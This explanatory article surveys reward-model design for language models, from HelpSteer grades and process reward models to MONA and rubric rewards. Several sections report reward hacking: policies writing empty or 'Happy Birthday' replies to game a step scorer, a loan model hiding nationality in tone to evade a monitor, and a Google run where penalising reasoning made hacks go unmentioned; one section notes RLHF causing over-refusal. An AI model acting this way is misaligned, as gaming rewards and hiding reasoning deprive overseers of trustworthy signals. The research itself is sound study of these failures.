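The five grades partly overlap. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that the other four grades did not help a reward model pick the better answer on RewardBench. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five grades.

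Narrower questions did not produce more agreement in HelpSteer2 either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, its annotators reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and 0.55 for verbosity. Agreement on coherence may be low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, which leaves little for annotators to agree about beyond chance. The final filter also removed answers on which annotators disagreed about helpfulness, but agreement was already higher for helpfulness before that step. Unlike a false sentence, which an annotator can point to, a complexity rating of 2 out of 4 depends on a personal scale.

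### Reward models that write

A reward model can also produce text. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues use this to locate faults without collecting new labels. They train the reward model on ordinary preference pairs to output the chosen answer whether it is given the rejected answer or the chosen one.

Suppose the policy writes "The loan costs 5% a year" and the reward model rewrites this as "The loan costs 7% a year". Each word before the first difference gets +1, and "5%" gets −1. The remaining words, "a year", each get 0 if the reward model would have written the same word next, given the policy's text up to that point, and −1 if not.

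Zhou and colleagues tested this on two known problems with RLHF. In a summarisation dataset, the preferred summary was the longer one 61% of the time. Ordinary RLHF lengthened the summaries of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by about 10%, while the new method lengthened them by about 1%. In safety training, ordinary RLHF taught models to refuse instead of giving safe and useful answers. Llama2-7B's helpfulness score, measured by a separate model, fell from −2.65 to −12.23 under ordinary RLHF and to −4.03 under the new method. GPT-4 also judged the new method's answers safer.

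Much of that benefit came from showing the policy where it went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues added up the token scores and gave the policy only the total, Llama2-7B's helpfulness score fell to −8.22.

When trained with the negative scores alone, Llama2-7B produced empty answers 86% of the time and Gemma-2B did so 68.5% of the time. An empty answer contains no faults, so it scores well under a reward that only penalises faults.

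The method uses the same preferences as ordinary RLHF, so it cannot correct a specification error in them. If raters preferred flattery, the reward model would learn to rewrite frank answers as flattering ones. The method can also penalise an equally good synonym only because the reward model would have used another word.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained reward models to write a critique before giving a score. The best of these scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best ordinary reward models. Writing critiques took more than 100 times as much compute per judgement, which makes these models impractical for much of RLHF.

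Training a model to copy human explanations worked less well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write an annotator's reasons and then name the preferred response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same model trained only to name the preferred response scored 90.0%. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and the annotators wrote their reasons freely, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result.

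### Deciding how much each part counts

One of the two answers about paying off debts is correct but curt, and the other is warm but wrong about an interest rate. Suppose annotators grade each answer from 0 to 4 for accuracy and for warmth, and the developer adds the grades using fixed weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
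| Correct but curt | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Warm, wrong interest rate | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on accuracy falls below 0.6. A badly chosen weight is therefore a specification error, because it can make training favour the wrong answer even when every grade is right. A rater who picks the better answer weighs its qualities herself, perhaps differently for each prompt, whereas with separate grades the developer sets one weighting for all prompts.

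A quality's stated weight can also differ from its influence in training. GRPO divides the scores in a group by their standard deviation. If all the answers to a prompt are equally accurate, warmth alone determines which ones GRPO favours, and the training signal is the same whether warmth has a weight of 0.3 or 0.003.

Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed. The scores below come from their own reward models.

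| Training | Clauses without a relevance fault | Sentences without a factual fault | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Only the middle setting beat ordinary RLHF on all three measures. With a weight of 0.4, the policy gave short, relevant answers that were less factual than ordinary RLHF's. With 0.2, it wrote longer answers that drew more on the passages and strayed from the question more often. Adjusting the weight can customise a model for different users, as Wu and colleagues say, but a change of 0.1 can also remove the method's advantage on one of the three measures.

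Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages, which made its answers 76% longer than with all three models. The completeness score rose to its highest level. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly and made up facts. Each reward model had limited how far the policy could exploit the others.

Developers often choose weights by checking them against another proxy. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues calculated a "goodness" score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, which they also used to test their reward models. Correctness had the largest weight, yet the policy's result on TruthfulQA, their test of correctness, fell from 60.3% to 56.3% when they trained it on this score with PPO. They suspect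 the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. That would be a generalisation error, and changing the weights might not fix it.

HelpSteer2 also tested SteerLM, which needs no weighted sum to set the policy's goal. It trains the policy to write answers with stated grades, so a developer can ask for a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 2. The developer still has to choose the grades. Asking for 4 on everything had worked for the first HelpSteer, but with HelpSteer2's longer answers, asking for 2 on verbosity and complexity gave better results.

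The reward signals in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used product, were badly weighted. OpenAI explains that a model's behaviour depends on its set of reward signals "and their relative weighting". Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were often informative, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. The update's changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed each one separately, but the company says that together they weakened the primary reward signal.

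A signal can lose influence in this way without anyone changing it. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the developer adds the clicks with a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, so its standard evaluations would not have exposed the shift directly. Its explanation is an early assessment that gives no weights and reports no training run without the clicks, so we don't know how much the clicks contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction describes the target better but is much harder to measure than a click.

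### What a comment adds to a vote

Richer labels are worth collecting only if they contain information that a simple choice doesn't. In the HelpSteer3 test from the August 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, adding scores and comments to one annotator's choice did little to improve predictions of the majority's choice. The survey notes that the result depends on what is being predicted, which here was another choice. There are other reasons to think the test understated the value of comments.

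The annotator's choice was one of the votes used to determine the majority. If three people vote by tossing coins, without reading the answers, each vote still matches the majority 75% of the time. Each vote therefore carries about 0.19 bits of information about the result, out of a possible 1.

The dataset had also lost many of the pairs where comments could have helped most. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to grade each pair from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no option for a tie. They kept the three closest grades and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2. Two of the kept grades could therefore favour different responses only if both were "slightly better". This filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs where people reasonably wanted different things and a comment might have explained why.

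Finally, the survey used a small language model to convert each comment into 384 numbers and a simple statistical model to make the predictions. It argues that any resulting bias would affect every type of feedback in the same direction. But a simple model may miss much of what a paragraph means, even though it can use all the information in a yes-or-no vote.

The survey's more favourable results for comments also have limits. Comments predicted the strength of a preference, but this could be partly because someone explaining a "slightly better" grade may well repeat those words. The survey also found that the difference between the comments on two answers tended to point in the same direction as the difference between the answers. The average similarity was low (0.07, where 1 is a perfect match), but it was 0 when the comments were shuffled.

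A fairer test would train reward models on votes and on comments about the same answers, then see which better identifies correct answers. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. They used a language model to turn HelpSteer3's comments into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The model had to support each judgement with a quote from the comment. They kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle.

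| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences (Bradley–Terry) | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Principles, with one chosen for each type of test question | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Principles, with "accuracy of information" used throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |

Both benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can identify the correct answer rather than predict the annotators' votes. The comments helped, but more than half of the lead on JudgeBench depended on the researchers choosing a suitable principle for each type of question, which is another form of the weighting decision. The choice of data mattered too. In the earlier *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on the multilingual part of the dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and one trained only on the English part scored 73.7% on JudgeBench. Combining the parts may have mixed different standards in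 one score.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, which tests qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. The principles model scored 91.6% and the Bradley–Terry model 89.5%. A version that reasoned in writing before answering scored only 83.8%, although it had beaten both on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that it gave too much weight to correctness, even when judging other qualities, because it started from a model trained mainly to get maths and code right.

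Training Qwen3-32B with GRPO on this reasoning version raised its Arena-Hard v2 score from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training on the Bradley–Terry model. The two reward models differed both in their labels and in whether they reasoned before scoring, so the comments may account for only part of the difference.

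## Rewarding each step of the work

A finished answer can look sound even when the work behind it is flawed. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* scores each step towards it. These scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM) trained to judge steps. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer but a person or another model has to judge the steps.

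For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked one of the models they had trained how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the right number through a false statement.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
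| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

The outcome label records only whether the final answer was 12, so every step gets the same label. The process label is negative from the first major mistake onward. Training on the outcome label would make the model more likely to write that a day has two days. If developers want sound reasoning as well as right answers, using the outcome label is a specification error, even though the label is accurate about the answer.

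### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One imitated solutions written by people, so it learned from every step. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right final answer. When each took a majority vote among 96 attempts, they got about the same share of final answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%).

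The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the other model's. These rates are rough. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

The type of label mattered much less once a reward model chose among the imitating model's attempts. The share with a wrong step fell to 3.5% with a reward model trained on step labels and to 4.4% with one trained on outcome labels. The outcome-trained reward model had in effect learned to check steps, since its verdicts matched human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking a step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They expect the two kinds of feedback to agree less outside maths. A wrong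 step seldom helps a model reach the right answer to a maths problem, but manipulating a user may well raise the user's reported satisfaction.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, since the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

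Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. Three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. When the PRM chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

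The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical ones, using labels from the large PRM instead of people. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work, so the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. Their results therefore show that a PRM can choose well among ordinary solutions, but not what happens when a policy is trained to maximize the PRM's score.

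### Where step labels come from now

Paying people to label steps is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some researchers also train step judges with formal verification tools, while others apply PRMs to agents, which are models that act in an environment. It is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate an action's value from what eventually happened.

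*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. A model reasons about each step of a solution, predicts whether the final answer is right, and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. The idea is that a model has to judge steps well to predict outcomes well. Step checking has also spread beyond maths to science, medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), laboratory protocols in biology.

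Labels estimated from outcomes are easy to produce, but they can bring back the error that step labels were meant to remove. Nearly all continuations of Tyrion's second step would end at 12, so the step would get a high score even though it claims that a day has two days.

PRMs have worked less well as training rewards than as a way to choose among finished solutions. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that using PRM scores as the main reward is risky, because policies trained directly on them can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better.

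### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Part of the trouble lies in how training combines the scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared two rules. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, sometimes discounting later ones. Their alternative credits it with the lowest score from that point on. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ out of $n$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ without discounting is

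$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

The table applies both rules to scores from a training example by Cheng and colleagues, who count the steps with negative scores as incorrect. The first three steps only plan the work.

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
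|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy becomes more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution. Planning is easy to do without error, so the policy can collect high scores by planning and never start on the problem. The sum also keeps growing as steps are added, whatever they contribute. Ten steps scored at 0.9 total 9, and twenty total 18. When the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

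In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smoothed version of the minimum. They multiply each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$, which is largest for the lowest scores, and then add up the results as usual. As $T$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the exact minimum.

They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right averaged 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

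The policy still exploited the PRM's flaws later in training. At about step 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design, which scores each step from left to right without information about whether anything follows, so a harmless opening is rated as acceptable. The minimum does not help here because it gives no reward for finishing, like the penalties-only reward that led Zhou and colleagues' models to give empty answers. Cheng and colleagues saw this hack in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

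To fix this, they supplied the right final answer for a tenth of the problems and rewarded the policy for matching it. The maths model's average rose to 53.3% and the hack did not appear. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average was within a point of what either kind of reward achieved alone. The mixture also scored 2 to 3 points higher on the other two models.

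Checking final answers did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and the collapse came just five updates after the first of these. They tried withholding the reward from repetitive solutions, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their measure didn't detect.

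### Approving steps without training on outcomes

A policy can also prepare in one step to exploit its reward in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive to do this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise the immediate reward plus everything expected later:

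$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA drops the sum and replaces it with an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate before seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

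The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested this in three environments, each built to contain a hack that takes more than one step.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests, then code that passes only those |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite | Encode the nationality in the rewrite |
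| Camera Dropbox | Push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the task | Block the camera with one block and score twice |

The camera example is a simple grid world. The agent earns 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. If blocking the camera takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses 0.2 points but can earn another point, so ordinary training favours blocking it. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera receives only its immediate reward of −0.01 plus any approval from the overseer, who gives none if they see no use in the move.

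The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the same rewards for both training methods. In the programming task, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, as judged by better tests kept out of training. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the task less realistic.

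The loan task used data constructed so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions scored higher than they could have without information about nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and those of an English applicant with identical figures as "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality on the form changed this model's decisions but not the MONA model's.

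MONA removes the opportunity to combine errors across steps without making either reward more accurate. The final reward in the loan task still favoured discrimination, a specification error, but it no longer shaped how the model wrote the summary. A model can still exploit an error within one step, such as by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right outputs, or by flattering a user in a single reply. It also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, so judgement error in the approvals remains.

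The protection depends on approving steps without using their outcomes. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used the result as approval. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to tone. For the same reason, they rule out several automatic methods of labelling steps, including those that score a step by running continuations from it. MONA therefore can't use the cheapest way to get step labels and needs overseers who can foresee what will be useful.

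Because of that requirement, a policy trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and some of that loss may reflect worse real performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves by foresight would probably have rejected it. Approval doesn't have to be perfect, since the method still worked in the grid world with moderately noisy estimates. With very noisy ones, the agent had to look several steps ahead to complete the task, and looking too far ahead brought the hack back.

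Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure how much MONA reduces performance on realistic tasks. They advised developers not to train early-2025 systems with it, because monitoring could still catch most hacks and the possible harm was limited. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### Penalising what a model admits

The loan monitor penalised certain words in the model's working. In October 2026, Google described a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's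 Shortform* (2026), a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reproduces them.

During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

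One accidental run can show that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how large it would be in a bigger model. Google's one useful comparison was a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since hacking can increase during reinforcement learning without any such penalty.

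The comparison matters because a model may conceal something for reasons other than a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the loan monitor, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the penalty did not teach it to hide the information in that experiment.

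Google's result does not count against grading steps for correctness. If a PRM penalizes the claim that a day has two days, the policy can recover the reward by writing a true step. But the sentence "I will just return the expected output" may already be true, and the policy can avoid a penalty on it either by giving up the shortcut or, usually more easily, by leaving out the sentence.

The two can overlap in practice. If a PRM grades a model's private reasoning and marks down a step for proposing a shortcut, it penalises the model for revealing the shortcut. Even an accurate step grade assesses only the written reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues caution may not match the computation that produced the answer.

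Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding written reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's output. This requires no labels or monitor, so the model has no monitor to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. However, the reward does not require the reasoning to be correct, and a false step can be as informative as a correct one about the answer that follows.

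## Rubrics as rewards

Medical advice is harder to divide into steps than a maths solution, but a doctor can still list what a good answer must contain. A *rubric* is a list of such requirements as weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing.

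Wu and colleagues needed people to define the faults and mark them to produce their fine-grained labels. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models for both tasks, so every prompt could have its own criteria.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

Researchers at the data company Scale AI began with medical and scientific questions that already had reference answers. They gave each question and its answer to a strong OpenAI model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to be one sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

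The model also sorted the criteria into four categories, and Gunjal and colleagues set the weight of each by hand: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding it.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies shortened versions of four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and warns against correcting too fast. Answer B works through the formula, calls the acidosis severe, gives the same warning and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

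| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Says the test results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

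In the method's *explicit* version, the judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if answer $\hat y$ meets it and 0 if not. Both answers get 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, although B recommends five times the dose. The instructions for writing medical rubrics define a criterion as essential if missing it makes an answer invalid. In a weighted sum, however, an answer can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting less important ones.

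In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric with its category labels and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A judge grading this way can treat the dangerous dose as decisive, but developers can't see how it weighed the criteria. The implicit version also requires fewer judgments, since grading 16 answers against 7.5 criteria takes 16 grades instead of the explicit version's roughly 120 separate verdicts.

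Training then followed the usual GRPO loop for 300 steps. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them.

Partial credit suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. Suppose the reward is a simple pass or fail and each of $G$ answers passes with probability $p$. All of them get the same verdict with probability

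$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time, leaving no variation in score. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Scores varied within 44% of groups of answers when the reward combined a rubric with search results, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. As with Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards, this variation makes the proxy easier to optimise but not necessarily more accurate.

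### HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

Gunjal and colleagues trained separate policies on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that also uses rubrics. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so harmful content can offset points an answer earned on other criteria. They tested the scientific policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

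The main comparison was with direct grading, in which GPT-4o-mini graded each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit version did best overall, beating direct grading by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in relative terms. (A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 24% to about 31%.) Gunjal and colleagues describe the explicit version's fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

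They also tried the same four criteria for every prompt: correct, complete, concise and useful. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute the difference to general criteria missing what a particular question requires. A judge told to check for "correct information" has to know that 780 mEq is too much, whereas a judge with the prompt's own rubric only has to look for 150.

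GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test. The test used physicians' criteria that the policy had not trained on, so the policy could not simply have learned the rubrics, but it could still have learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts. If GPT-4o-mini gives credit for mentioning a danger in passing, training will encourage passing mentions and the test will count them as progress. The directly graded policy was trained with the same judge, but not to satisfy it one criterion at a time. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its answers are known in advance, and the gain on it was much smaller.

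HealthBench scores depend on the grader in other ways too. The standard grader is GPT-4.1, whose verdicts matched physicians' with a macro-F1 of 0.709, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). (Macro-F1 weights met and unmet criteria equally, and 1 is a perfect match.) Physicians agreed with one another at about the same level. *MeditronFO* (2026) instead used Gemma-4-31B, which graded 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on criteria that many conversations share but more leniently on criteria written for a single conversation. Adding a constant to the scores cannot correct for such a difference, so Gunjal and colleagues' scores are comparable with one another but not with HealthBench scores from other graders.

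Even criteria written by physicians can be faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The model flagged 29.6% of criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. Those figures depend on the model used, but the study also found that splitting combined criteria into separate ones was alone enough to change the scores of the same answers.

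### Reference answers or rubrics?

The medical rubrics contained information from reference answers that direct grading lacked. To separate the two effects, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Physicians had already written rubrics for these prompts, so the researchers could compare human-written criteria with model-written ones.

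| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single grade | 23.9% |
| Single grade, judged against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics outperformed simple grading by 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2.

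Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, against 31.7% for grading against a reference. They write that it "significantly surpasses" reference grading, but they report no margin of error for the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, a run that appears to use the same kind of training as the last row (o3-mini rubrics based on reference answers, with the same 3,500 prompts) scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. The two runs may have combined the criteria differently, but a 1.3-point gap between such similar set-ups makes a 0.3-point lead uninformative. The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over the physicians' is uninformative for the same reason.

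The weakest rubrics, written without a reference, matched grading against one and beat simple grading by 8.1 points. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. Since the model had no new facts, the gain presumably came from making the judge consider specific points before grading.

Rubrics seem to help most when the judge is weaker. In another set of training runs, they raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. But the benefit did not shrink steadily as judge size increased, since the gain with a 14-billion-parameter judge was only 0.1 points.

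In a test with about 3,000 pairs of health answers, rubrics also helped judges of every size tell the better answer from the worse one. The researchers made the worse answers by having OpenAI's o3 damage approved ones, for instance by removing a warning or replacing a specific dose with vague advice. Checklists are well suited to catching such omissions, so the result may be weaker evidence that rubrics help with subtler faults.

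More criteria helped training, but weighting them did not. A policy trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric and 38.8% for the full rubric without category labels. Weights mattered more in Wu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their reward models conflicted, whereas the criteria in a rubric often overlap. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the reward is the share of criteria met.

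Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to predict which mistakes an answer is likely to contain. The pitfalls' wording may also have contributed. Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, which works only if an answer meets the criterion by avoiding the mistake. But they instructed the model to begin pitfalls with phrases such as "Does not mention", and the original acidosis rubric has a pitfall of that form. If the judge received it unchanged, with a positive weight, an answer would earn points for leaving the warning out.

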